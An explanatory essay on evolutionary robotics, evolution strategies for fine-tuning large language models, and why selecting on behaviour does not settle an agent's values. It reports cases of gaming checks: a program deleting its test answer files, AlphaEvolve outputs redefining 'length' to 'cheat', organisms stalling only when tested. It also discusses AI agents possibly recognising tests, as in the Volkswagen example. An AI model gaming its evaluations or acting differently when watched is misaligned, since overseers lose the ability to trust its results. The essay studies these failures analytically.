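In Jakobi's simulator, a leg in the air still pushed the robot along a little, which was obviously absurd, but it pushed less the higher it was. A controller therefore scored best by lifting the legs that were moving the wrong way and planting the others, as a real walking robot must. Penalties discouraged falling over and dragging the belly. The simulator was roughly right about good walking, and its errors about bad walking did not lead to high scores, so Jakobi varied nothing at random. Reliable controllers took about 3,500 generations to evolve, or 14 hours of computing.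 He states that they worked on the real robot but gives no measurements, because its legs had no position sensors.

Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998), in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, say that controllers evolved in this way will almost certainly transfer, as long as the simulation includes the right amount of variation. Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to vary or how, so a user may need many experiments just to tune the simulator. This objection seems fair, because Jakobi himself warns that the features with no basis in reality can be hard to spot, and accepts that for many robots nobody knows beforehand which physics the successful behaviour will involve.

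### Learning where the simulator is right

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux developed the transferability approach, in which the program uses a few real trials to learn which controllers the simulator models accurately and steers selection towards them.

1. A population of 40 controllers evolves in the simulator for 200 generations.
2. Every 20 generations, the experimenters run one controller on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest. They measure how far its real path departs from its simulated path.
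3. The program uses these measurements to predict the mismatch for every other controller. Each prediction is a weighted average of the measured mismatches, in which the most similar controllers count most. Similarity depends on simulated distance, average body height and final heading.
4. Selection favours both a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch.
5. At the end, the experimenters take the controller that goes furthest in simulation among those whose predicted match is good enough.

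A run needs about 8,000 simulated trials but only about ten real ones, or 100 seconds of actual walking.

Predicting the real distance directly would amount to building a new simulator from ten trials, but a mismatch between simulation and reality often has an obvious sign. For example, simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and body height alone is enough to identify these cases.

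The resulting controllers went about as far in reality as in simulation, and further on the real robot than those from any other method in the comparison. One alternative evolved controllers directly on the robot with 20 real trials, and another adjusted a simulator-evolved controller in ten steps on the robot. The approach missed the best gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm, because it avoids any gait that the simulator models inaccurately, even one that would work well in reality. The problem was also easy, with two parameters and many good solutions. A network with thousands of weights could probably fail in more ways than ten trials would reveal.

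Robot training today owes more to Jakobi's idea. Much of it uses reinforcement learning in simulation, and a standard protection against the reality gap is domain randomisation, which trains the controller across many simulators with different values for friction, mass and similar quantities. Muratore, Gienger and Peters use it in *Assessing Transferability From Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* to counter what they call simulation optimisation bias, in which an optimiser exploits a simulator's errors and the resulting behaviour can damage the robot.

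The bias can arise even with randomisation, because training uses only a finite sample of simulators. The best score on that sample is on average higher than the best average score any controller could achieve across the whole range of simulators. Lucky trials can cause a winner to be overrated in the same way, but here the luck is in which simulators were sampled. A larger sample reduces the bias.

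Varying physical quantities in this way corresponds to Jakobi's third step. His second step is more demanding because it covers every feature of the simulator that has no real counterpart. A flaw that nobody thought to randomise is the same in every trial, however many simulators are used in training, so a controller can still come to rely on it.

### Loopholes in the scoring rule

Even in a perfect simulator, a fitness function can reward the wrong behaviour. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes show how varied these failures are but not how often they occur. They do say that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected.

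In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures made of blocks. To select for walking, he scored each creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The population evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. A tall body moves fast for a moment as it falls, and falling needs no control. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

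Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jumped, scoring each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

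The same problem occurs outside robotics. GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolving them, and its fitness score is the number of tests a program passes. In one experiment, the tests for a sorting program checked whether the numbers it returned were in order. GenProg evolved a variant that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

Another GenProg experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files, and the test program then gave all the variants perfect scores. Selection could therefore no longer favour working programs over broken ones.

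### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during tests

The loophole in Charles Ofria's experiment was in a test he had added as a safeguard. He worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer and compete for space. An organism that performed certain computational tasks ran faster, and so copied itself faster. To study how organisms come to tolerate harmful mutations, Ofria needed their copying rate to stop improving.

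Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and tested the mutant alone in a separate environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise again.

Ofria meant to remove improvements by deleting mutants that copied quickly in a test environment. The environment gave every mutant the same inputs, and organisms evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs and copied quickly otherwise. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because the system kept any fast mutants that happened to stall during the test.

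His first fix was to draw the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so that organisms could no longer use the inputs to tell the two environments apart. This slowed the rise but did not stop it. Organisms now performed the useful tasks at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of skipping it during the test, and if it survived, it could benefit from the task afterwards.

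Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent as the organisms lived, rather than in a separate test, and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. A brief test only samples behaviour, and the first version of the test ran under conditions that an organism could recognise. This is a more serious problem when the test is meant to measure an agent's aims.

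### An automated critic

By 2026, researchers could ask a program to look for loopholes before a run began. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs much as GenProg does, but a language model writes the changes. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues followed and interviewed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months.

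AlphaEvolve's developers listed the exploits they knew, and an automated critic checked each experiment's set-up against the list. Users could also try the evaluation function on a small scale first. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critic was good at finding common exploits in advance, but that others still often emerged during runs. One mathematician said that often, when a run seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". Another described a program that had defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it, so that the unchanged evaluation code was measuring something else.

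The critic checked the set-up against known patterns but didn't check the programs that evolved later. A run could generate tens of thousands of programs, many over a thousand lines long. In the formula, M is large, and p is probably much higher than with random mutation, because a language model can write a working new data type in one step. The study doesn't count exploits or compare runs with and without the critic, so its results don't show how many exploits the critic prevented.

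Some of the users' improvements to the score carried a similar risk. One mathematician's score counted only complete solutions, which gave the search no direction, so he and the AlphaEvolve team discussed partial credit. Partial credit helps a search to start, as it did for robots that could not yet win a game, but it also lets a program score well without ever solving the problem. The mathematician pointed out that in this kind of problem, covering 99% of the cases is very different from covering all of them. The team suggested a large penalty for each missing case.

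### Patching loopholes one by one

Once someone notices an exploit, they can fix the score or the simulator and run the search again. After Sims corrected his simulator and scoring, his creatures evolved many legitimate ways of moving. The GenProg researchers changed their tests, ruled out some program behaviours, and eventually got properly repaired programs. Lehman and colleagues count the exploits as a benefit because they reveal errors that would otherwise have stayed in the software.

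Other fixes, such as Krcah's second scoring rule and Ofria's random inputs, led to another exploit. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model to forbid this. The next search found arrangements that scored extremely well but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

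The success of patching depends on the size of the search as well as the number of loopholes left. If each variant has a small chance p of exploiting a loophole, the chance that a search of M variants finds at least one is close to 1 − e^(−pM), so only the product of p and M matters. With p at one in 100,000 and 48,000 variants, the chance is 38%. If patches cut p to one in a million but the next search tries 480,000 variants, the chance is still 38%. Patching therefore works well for a project that repeats searches of about the same size, but less well for one that uses each improvement in computing to try more variants.

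Someone also has to notice each exploit. Krcah was suspicious of a nearly tenfold improvement and watched the creatures. Ofria could compare his test, in which every surviving mutant looked no faster than its parent, with a record of copying rates in the main environment. Lehman and colleagues advise experimenters to look regularly at what their simulated robots are doing. Experimenters who do this will notice a robot that topples over, but they could easily mistake an exploit that adds 3% to the score of an otherwise normal walk for progress.

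## How complex evolved controllers have become

Evolved robot controllers stayed simple for a long time, even in runs where none exploited a loophole. In their 2008 survey, Nelson and colleagues found that researchers had evolved controllers for only a handful of distinct tasks on real robots. The most common were moving around and reaching a target, with or without avoiding obstacles. The most complex behaviours coordinated three or four abilities.

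In one experiment, a robot had to visit three places in a fixed order. It gained a point for reaching the next place and lost a point for reaching a place out of turn. A robot that only spun on the spot scored −30. Networks of six to ten neurons managed the task after 50 generations, with a population of about 200. Other examples were Nelson's capture-the-flag teams and robots that collected pegs.

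"Three or four" is an informal count, because researchers have no agreed way to separate one ability from the next. Still, a robot that can find a peg, grip it, carry it out of an arena and release it is much less capable than one that can tidy a room.

### Why the behaviours stayed simple

Nelson and colleagues blamed the fitness function. Scores in a run typically rise and then level off, which they took as a sign that the scores no longer reflected differences between controllers. Suppose the score is the number of games won out of ten, and every controller wins all ten. Some may still play much better than others, but selection can't favour them. This resembles the bootstrap problem but occurs at the end of a run. They thought efficiency was "not the limiting factor", and that evolving a light-seeking robot in half the computing time would not be a real advance.

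Their survey gives this some support. Several of the most complex behaviours, such as visiting three places, evolved under fitness scores that contained little knowledge of the solution, while many experimenters used elaborate functions to get simple homing or obstacle avoidance. The complexity therefore did not come from adding detail to the score.

But scores can level off for other reasons. The network may be too small for a better strategy, mutation may be unable to reach one, or noise may hide a difference that would show up over more trials. A flat fitness curve alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

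Other researchers suspected that the encoding was limiting complexity. If each leg of a six-legged robot needs 20 numbers, the algorithm has to find 120 numbers with a direct encoding, but only 20 with an encoding that copies one leg design six times. *Exploring New Horizons in Evolutionary Design of Robots* (Doncieux, Mouret and Bredeche, 2009) describes several encodings that allow such reuse. It adds that reuse may only help under suitable selection pressures, so the difficulty may not be "solely an encoding problem".

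Computing time limited some experiments. According to Doncieux and colleagues, evolution on real robots usually meant a population below 30 and fewer than 500 generations, or at most about 15,000 evaluations, which restricted the work to rather simple tasks. Simulators have since allowed far more evaluations, but Mertan and Cheney used their billions on robots crossing flat ground. They chose a small problem in order to map it completely, so their results don't show what the same computing power would do on a harder task.

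The environment may also have been too easy, or the steps between environments too large. In one experiment described by Nelson and colleagues, a population of 100 evolved for 200 generations to reach a goal past a simple wall, then for 200 more in an arena with a dead end, where the robot had to back away from the goal before it could reach it. This worked both with and without recurrent connections.

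Competition between evolving robots often fails to produce steadily harder environments. In another experiment, predator robots scored higher for catching prey quickly and prey scored higher for staying free. Both populations became competent within about 25 generations. After that, their performance rose and fell in cycles instead of continuing to improve. Testing robots against a selection of past opponents reduced the cycling somewhat.

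The remaining explanation for why evolved controllers have stayed simple is the number of parameters evolution has to search. On the sphere function, progress per evaluation falls as 1/n, where n is the number of parameters. Doncieux and colleagues report that the mature uses of evolution in robotics tuned between a dozen and a hundred parameters. If this explanation is right, evolving a network with billions of weights should be infeasible.

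### How robots learn now

Evolution did not become the standard way to build robot controllers. In 2016, Silva and colleagues still listed the reality gap, the bootstrap problem, deception and long evaluation times among the obstacles to its wider use in engineering.

In 2026, developers train leading robot controllers mostly by gradient descent. This method calculates, for every weight in a network at once, which way to change it to improve the training objective, then moves all the weights a little. Developers use it to train large networks to imitate recorded demonstrations, and in reinforcement learning, often in simulation, to teach skills such as walking.

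A single evaluation in a genetic algorithm gives one number for the whole network, while a gradient has one number for each weight. This is the main reason few people expected evolution to work on very large networks. The best test of that expectation has come from language models, networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

### Moving one network with many variants

The method that worked was an evolution strategy, which keeps a single network and moves the list of all its weights, θ, toward the average weights of its better-scoring variants. Each generation has three steps.

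1. Create N variants. Variant i has weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the changes.
2. Test every variant and standardise the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the result Fᵢ.
3. Update the network:

θ ← θ + (α/Nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here α sets the size of the update. A variant with an above-average score has a positive Fᵢ, which moves the network toward that variant's random change, while a below-average score gives a negative Fᵢ, which moves the network in the opposite direction. With two variants, the standardised scores are +1 and −1 unless the variants tie, so the network moves toward the better one and away from the worse one. The next generation starts from the updated network, and no variant survives, however well it scores.

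*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) credits Tim Salimans and colleagues with first scaling evolution strategies up to deep networks, in 2017. In those experiments, evolution strategies matched reinforcement learning in control tasks and games, but needed more samples and a population of about 10,000. In the same year, Felipe Such and colleagues got encouraging results from a genetic algorithm that used mutation but no crossover, on networks of up to about four million weights.

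For the next eight years, the networks in such experiments rarely grew much larger. A 2019 analysis found that the computation needed to search a network's weights directly rises with the square of their number. Researchers who wanted to evolve language models therefore usually changed only a small part of each model. One group evolved 325 numbers in a model's last layer, and another evolved up to 1,600 in a small add-on. A genetic algorithm that changed about 9.5 million weights did worse than gradient descent.

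### Thirty variants and billions of weights

In September 2025 Qiu and colleagues applied an evolution strategy to every weight of language models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 variants per generation. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes this as breaking a long-held assumption that populations had to number in the thousands.

Storing 30 copies of such a model would take a lot of memory, so the program stored only each variant's random seed, from which it could regenerate the variant's random changes exactly. To test a variant, it added these changes to the model one layer at a time, then subtracted them afterwards to restore the original. The models always gave their most probable answer, so a variant's score on a fixed set of questions did not depend on chance.

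The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, one solution is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO. GRPO generates several answers to each question, compares their scores with the group's average, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely. PPO, an older algorithm, usually uses a second network to estimate how well the model will do.

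All the methods had the same number of question evaluations. The table shows accuracy on Countdown for four of the seven models, which come from the Qwen and Llama families. The GRPO column gives the better result from two group sizes.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
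| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models, even though it used the same settings for every model and the researchers tuned the reinforcement-learning settings for each one.

Later comparisons were less one-sided. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, January 2026) compared evolution with GRPO on two small models, using Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were about four points or less, but on Countdown the smaller Llama model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution.

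Both groups trained the same 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues got 37.3% accuracy with evolution and 14.8% with GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% and 56.4%. Both methods did better in the second study, but GRPO's accuracy rose far more. Differences in implementation, settings or how the groups measured accuracy could explain this, so a poor GRPO baseline may account for much of evolution's lead in the first study.

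*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, April 2026) reports that evolution was ahead on all four tasks after 300 updates, by between 1.5 and 5.2 points. It's hard to say which method is more accurate in general, but evolution's competitive results are enough to show that it can work in a large search space.

### A resistance to some loopholes

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give shorter answers. They scored each answer by how close its length was to that of the shortest correct answer, without checking whether it was right. In some GRPO runs, the model learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. A strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented this. The evolution runs never produced such strings, even without the penalty, and scored about as well.

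Their explanation is that an evolution strategy improves the average score of many variants. A trick adds little to that average if it works for one exact set of weights but fails after small random changes to them. This resembles the "survival of the flattest" in digital organisms.

The protection should only work against fragile tricks. Karl Sims' tall creatures scored well by falling over, and a slightly different tall creature could score well the same way. The evidence is also thin, with one task and four runs per setting.

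### Forgotten skills

Evolution did more damage than GRPO to what the models already knew. Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a passage. Under evolution, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended roughly 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO.

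Hoy and colleagues trained a four-billion-weight model on four tasks in succession, with 100 evolution updates for each. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on Countdown fell from 74.5% just after training on it to 64.9% after training on the other three tasks. With GRPO, it stayed at about 70%. On a broad test of general knowledge, the evolved model lost 3.7 points and the GRPO model gained 0.8. But on a test of following instructions, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

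To find the cause, they measured how far each method had moved the weights, using the straight-line distance between the old and new values. After the first task, the distance was 87.28 for evolution and 1.00 for GRPO. After all four tasks, it was 173.00 for evolution and 1.84 for GRPO.

Almost all of evolution's movement was random. If the score did not depend on the weights at all, the updates would be a random walk, and the squared distance after T updates of a network with d weights would average

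α²Td/N

(Here α absorbs the factor 1/σ in the update.) With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the predicted distance is 87 for T = 100 updates and 173 for T = 400. Both figures match the measurements almost exactly, even though the model was learning the tasks throughout. Each of the four billion weights typically moved by only about 0.0014 during the first task.

The random walk also helps explain when forgetting happens. Progress on a task stops when there is nothing left to learn, but the drift continues as long as the updates do. Stopping early therefore limits forgetting, and in the four-task experiment 100 updates per task caused much less of it than 300. A larger population also reduces the drift, since the distance is proportional to 1/√N for a population of size N, but every additional variant must be evaluated.

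GRPO and evolution changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Hoy and colleagues tested networks at several points on the straight line between the two trained models, and these did about as well as the trained models, sometimes better, so no region of failure separated the two. Most of the random changes to the weights had no noticeable effect on the trained tasks.

### Why the number of weights mattered so little

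In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that a trained language model learns a new task about as well when training adjusts a much smaller set of numbers, each of which changes many weights together, instead of adjusting every weight separately. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite a later result in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters.

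Few important directions would explain the success of small populations without contradicting the 1/n result. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, provide a formula that makes the connection. They treat the score near the current network as a slope of steepness g combined with a downward curve. If the slope accounts for most of the differences between variants, one update is expected to raise the score by about

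αg − α²K/(2N)

where α again absorbs 1/σ, and K is the curvature added up over all directions. The first term is the progress uphill. The second is the cost of random sideways movement, and directions in which the score is flat add nothing to it.

With the best choice of α, the gain is Ng²/(2K). If r directions are equally curved and the others are flat, one update removes about N/r of the remaining shortfall in score, or about 1/r per evaluation, provided that N is much smaller than r. On the sphere, every direction is curved, so r equals n and the share per evaluation is the classical 1/n.

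With 30 variants and seven billion equally important weights, halving the shortfall would take about 160 million updates. With 3,000 important directions, it would take 69 updates. The actual runs needed a few hundred, which under this simple model suggests that the number of important directions was at most in the low tens of thousands, far fewer than seven billion. This estimate is rough because real curvatures are unequal.

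The starting network matters just as much. Gan and Isola made random changes to the weights of trained models of different sizes and measured what share of the variants did better on a given task. The share rose steadily with model size, and for large models it was high enough that they could do without successive generations. They tested thousands of random variants once, kept the best 50, and chose each answer by a vote among them. This mostly matched PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy for the same amount of training computation, though it required running 50 models to answer each question.

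The same procedure failed on untrained networks, where accuracy stayed near zero at every size, and on a trained model with only 0.1 billion weights. The large models must already have contained most of what the tasks required, so random changes only had to bring it out.

Some of the gains from these changes were trivial. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19 points of one model's final 86.7% came from answers that the original model had got right but written in a format the marking program rejected. Another 12.3 points came from problems the original model had got wrong. The variants that improved most on one task also tended to get worse at others.

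### Progress without a single better variant

Dailey and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. At first, a good share of the 30 variants did better than the network they came from. Partway through training, that share fell to about zero, but the network kept improving. A genetic algorithm that copied only the variants that beat their parent would by then have had none to copy.

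The explanation depends on having a very large number of weights. Every variant changes all of them at random, and with billions of random numbers the total size of the change is almost the same for each variant. If the network is already good, a change of that size lowers every variant's score by a similar amount, and subtracting the average score removes this shared loss. This leaves the smaller difference between variants that happened to move slightly uphill and those that moved slightly downhill. Averaging then strengthens the uphill part relative to the sideways movement, as it does on the sphere.

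Even with 30 variants, the network moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill. This works only because moving in most sideways directions barely changes fitness.

Dailey and colleagues tested two alternatives. Smaller random changes produced some variants that beat the original network, but training was slower because small, erratic changes in the model's answers obscured the differences in score. Moving the network toward only the best of the 30 variants, by the same distance as a normal update, also worked less well than averaging. The improvement per update grew with population size and levelled off at around 30.

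They saw the same effect with only 16 variants in a network of 60,000 weights that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a random start. A small population can therefore work without a trained network. But digit recognition is an easy problem in which almost any partial success raises the score, whereas on some robot tasks a random controller earns nothing.

Populations of fewer than thirty can also work. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) trained models on questions marked right or wrong and found that two variants could be enough if they did not standardise the scores. Standardising two scores discards the size of the gap, so a lead of one question moves the network as far as a lead of a hundred. Cho and Han attribute some failures of small populations to the way researchers processed the scores.

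A large number of weights doesn't by itself explain why evolved robot controllers stayed simple. The remaining, narrower explanation is that evolution struggles when performance depends on many directions in weight space and few networks with useful skills are close to the starting one. Most robot experiments began with random weights, the condition under which Gan and Isola's procedure failed. Starting from a broadly trained robot controller would probably help. But the language-model experiments don't show that evolution can build a long sequence of new abilities, because each task mostly drew on things the model could already partly do.

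### Mutations written by a language model

Language models have also changed how researchers produce variants. AlphaEvolve does not follow Beyer and Schwefel's rule that variation should ignore fitness, because its language model is given earlier programs and their scores. The model can also use what it learned from other people's programs.

Using a language model to mutate programs removes much of the encoding problem that Holland identified, because the model can rewrite a whole function and usually leave the program working. It also adds knowledge that selection would otherwise have to build up at a few bits per generation.

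Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the idea to robot training. A person describes the task and supplies a measure of success. A language model reads the simulator's code and writes several reward functions that score the robot's behaviour from moment to moment. Reinforcement learning trains a controller with each one. The program keeps the reward function whose controller did best on the measure of success, and the language model uses the training results to write improved versions. On most of the test tasks, these reward functions worked better than ones written by human experts.

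In Nelson and colleagues' classification, the language model writes a behavioural fitness function, and an aggregate fitness function selects it. The designer no longer has to work out which movements to reward, but still has to measure success.

Better proposals can greatly reduce the number of evaluations a search needs. Suppose a search needs 20 successive improvements. If one random mutation in 10,000 is an improvement, the search takes about 200,000 evaluations. If one in 20 of a language model's proposals is an improvement, it takes about 400. Writing each proposal takes much more computation than changing a few numbers, and a model may keep returning to familiar ideas. But a designer with enough computation for 200,000 short tests could instead make each of the 400 tests up to 500 times as thorough, not counting the computation used to write the proposals.

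There is good reason to use the savings that way. A search with blind mutation may stall long before it reaches the region where a higher score no longer serves the designer's aim, but a search with competent proposals gets there sooner. In Eureka, a mistake in the measure of success affects every choice between reward functions, and a language model that writes better code will only help the search satisfy the mistaken measure more fully.

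## Why selecting on behaviour does not settle values

Suppose the measure of success is exactly right. A robot earns one point for each object it carries to a nest and no points for anything else. Each trial has seven objects, and a lamp always hangs over the nest. One controller carries objects to the nest, and another carries them to the brightest place it can find. Both deliver all seven objects in every trial, so they get the same score and selection can't favour either.

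When someone moves the lamp to the other end of the arena, the first controller still fills the nest. The second still finds all seven objects and steers round the obstacles, but it delivers the objects to the wrong place. The two controllers have equal skill, which is the ability to bring about a given outcome, but they differ in value, which is what an agent's choices aim at, including in situations where nobody has tested the agent.

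More practice at carrying objects would only let the lamp-seeking robot take more of them to the wrong place, whereas a controller that performs badly because of the reality gap does need more skill.

Saying that a small network "aims at" something is shorthand for where the objects end up as conditions change. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept this way of talking even for a chess program, which plays as if it wanted to win but has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. The designer of the fetching robot has the same problem whether or not the robot has such a conception, because the objects end up under the lamp either way.

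### From equal scores to different aims

The lamp is one case of a general argument.

1. Selection acts only on scores.
2. Scores come from behaviour in a finite number of situations.
3. Agents with different values can behave identically in all of those situations.
4. An agent's values matter most in situations that nobody tested.

So selection alone does not ensure that an agent has the value its designer intended.

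A count supports the third step. Suppose each situation has 20 features that can be present or absent, such as a lit lamp or an obstacle near the nest. That gives 2²⁰, or about a million, situations. If the robot chooses between two destinations in each one, then 1,000 tests in different situations fix 1,000 of its choices and leave more than a million open. This means 2^1,047,576 different rules pass every test. Nearly all of them are arbitrary combinations of choices that no small network would compute, so the count does not show how likely evolution is to find a bad one.

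A reader's comment on the essay *The evolution argument sucks* gives a general version of the argument that applies to any method of optimisation, including gradient descent and genetic algorithms. Tuning a system with many parameters until it scores well doesn't reveal how it achieves the score, so nobody can safely infer what it will do in new conditions without studying it further. The system's values may still be fine.

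### Ways to narrow the choice

A designer can weaken the second step by testing in more situations. If the lamp is away from the nest in a share q of trials, the chance that n trials include no such case is (1 − q)^n. When the lamp is moved in one trial in 100 on average, this chance is 37% for 100 trials and less than 1% for 500. If the lamp never moves, adding trials does not help. Jakobi varied his simulators for the same reason, and both methods are limited by what the designer thinks to vary. A designer who moves the lamp may still leave the nest in the same corner, or on the only dark patch of floor, in every trial, and a controller could rely on either cue instead.

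Broader testing also assumes that an agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that lowered emissions during official tests. Hendrycks thinks an AI agent could also learn to recognise a test. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to do so without any intention to deceive.

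The first step looks weaker if the designer can inspect the controller as well as score it. This is easy with a dozen sensors, because the designer can cut the connections from the light sensors and see where the objects go. Large networks are much harder to interpret, and Boudry and Friederich describe deep learning systems as largely opaque to the engineers who build them.

Hendrycks doubts that inspection would be enough even if people could reliably read an AI's beliefs and make it report them honestly. Selection could then favour agents with false beliefs about their own motives, which would honestly give the wrong answer. He bases this on human self-deception, so it is a possibility rather than a finding about AI. A simpler version of the worry is that once the result of an inspection affects which agents reproduce, it is part of the score, and selection favours whatever passes. An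 inspection that the designer saves for the end avoids this because its result played no part in selection, just as fresh trials give a fair estimate of a lucky winner's performance.

Another reply to the third step is that the designer will probably get the intended value if evolution tends to find simple rules and the intended value is the simplest of the many rules that fit the tests. Which rule is simplest depends on the robot's sensors. For a robot with light sensors, seeking the lamp may take two connections, while recognising the nest from every direction may take dozens.

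In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, AI researcher Quintin Pope quotes a passage from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* that measures an aim's simplicity by its description length, the amount of information needed to specify it. An aim such as getting food has a short description because the senses provide evidence about food. Early humans had no evidence about DNA, so an aim of spreading their genes would have required a built-in model of genetics. A bias toward simplicity should therefore favour values that an agent's inputs make obvious over others.

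The fourth step is false for some robots. If a robot will only be used where the lamp hangs over the nest, both controllers work and the designer doesn't need to care which one evolved.

### What happens to a value the tests barely detect

Moving the lamp in a few trials gives the nest-seeking controller a small advantage. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for how much an advantage of that kind is worth. In a population of N, take a single variant that leaves 1 + s copies on average for every one that its competitors leave. The chance that its descendants eventually take over the population is about

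(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

As s approaches zero, this approaches 1/N, so a variant with no advantage takes over a population of 100 with probability 1%.

Suppose that, in the fetching task, a population of lamp-seekers produces one nest-seeking mutant. Each controller gets one trial, and the lamp is away from the nest in one trial in 1,000. A lamp-seeker scores zero in such a trial and the same as the mutant in all others. In two-way tournaments with ties decided at random, the mutant wins 50.05% of the time and gets 1.001 copies on average, so s = 0.001, the fraction of trials in which the lamp is away from the nest.

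Mutation can also turn nest-seekers back into lamp-seekers. If the lamp-seekers' disadvantage is the same size, replacing s with −s in the formula gives their chance of taking over. The nest-seekers' chance is e^(2(N−1)s) times as large. If such mutations are rare, this ratio determines what share of a very long run the population spends seeking the nest.

| Trials with the lamp moved | s | Chance that one nest-seeking mutant takes over | Long-run share of nest-seeking, with both mutations equally common | The same, with lamp-seeking mutations ten times as common |
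|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.1% | 55% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 2.3% | 88% | 42% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 18% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Moving the lamp once in 1,000 trials penalises the wrong value, but it raises the mutant's chance of taking over only from 1% to 1.1%. Chance almost entirely determines whether the population acquires a value that its tests barely detect. Moving the lamp in one trial in ten makes a big difference, and the designer only has to think of doing it.

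The last column adds the effect of simplicity. If mutation produces lamp-seekers more easily than nest-seekers, moving the lamp in one trial in 100 is no longer enough to make the intended value the usual outcome. A larger population helps, because the outcome depends mainly on the population size N multiplied by the selective advantage s. With 10,000 controllers, an s of 0.001 makes a mutant about 20 times as likely to take over as one with no advantage.

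Kimura's formula treats the value as the only difference between the genomes. In a real run, a value can spread along with a skill, as bad genes can spread along with good ones. If the next controller with a much better grip happens to be a lamp-seeker, and the grip gives it an s of 0.1, it has an 18% chance of taking over and spreading its value through the population.

### What human evolution shows

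People have nevertheless suggested evolving good values, partly because evolution produced ours. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists evolutionary selection among several ways of giving a machine values. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the idea that since humans evolved values that humans find desirable, perhaps it would not be too hard to breed digital agents with desirable values.

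Bostrom calls the problem of giving an artificial agent the values we intend the value-loading problem. It is difficult partly because of timing. An unintelligent agent may be unable to represent any value that matters to people, while a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its motives. A population of fetching robots has the first problem. No mutant aims at human welfare, so selection can't favour one that does.

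The same guide quotes a reply from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks teaching a computer ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. He argues that a machine able to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he finds it hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would then be technically difficult. But a machine could use its understanding of morality either to do what people approve of or to predict what they will fail to notice. Davis would instruct the machine to do nothing that certain admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of, but this works only if the machine already aims to follow instructions.

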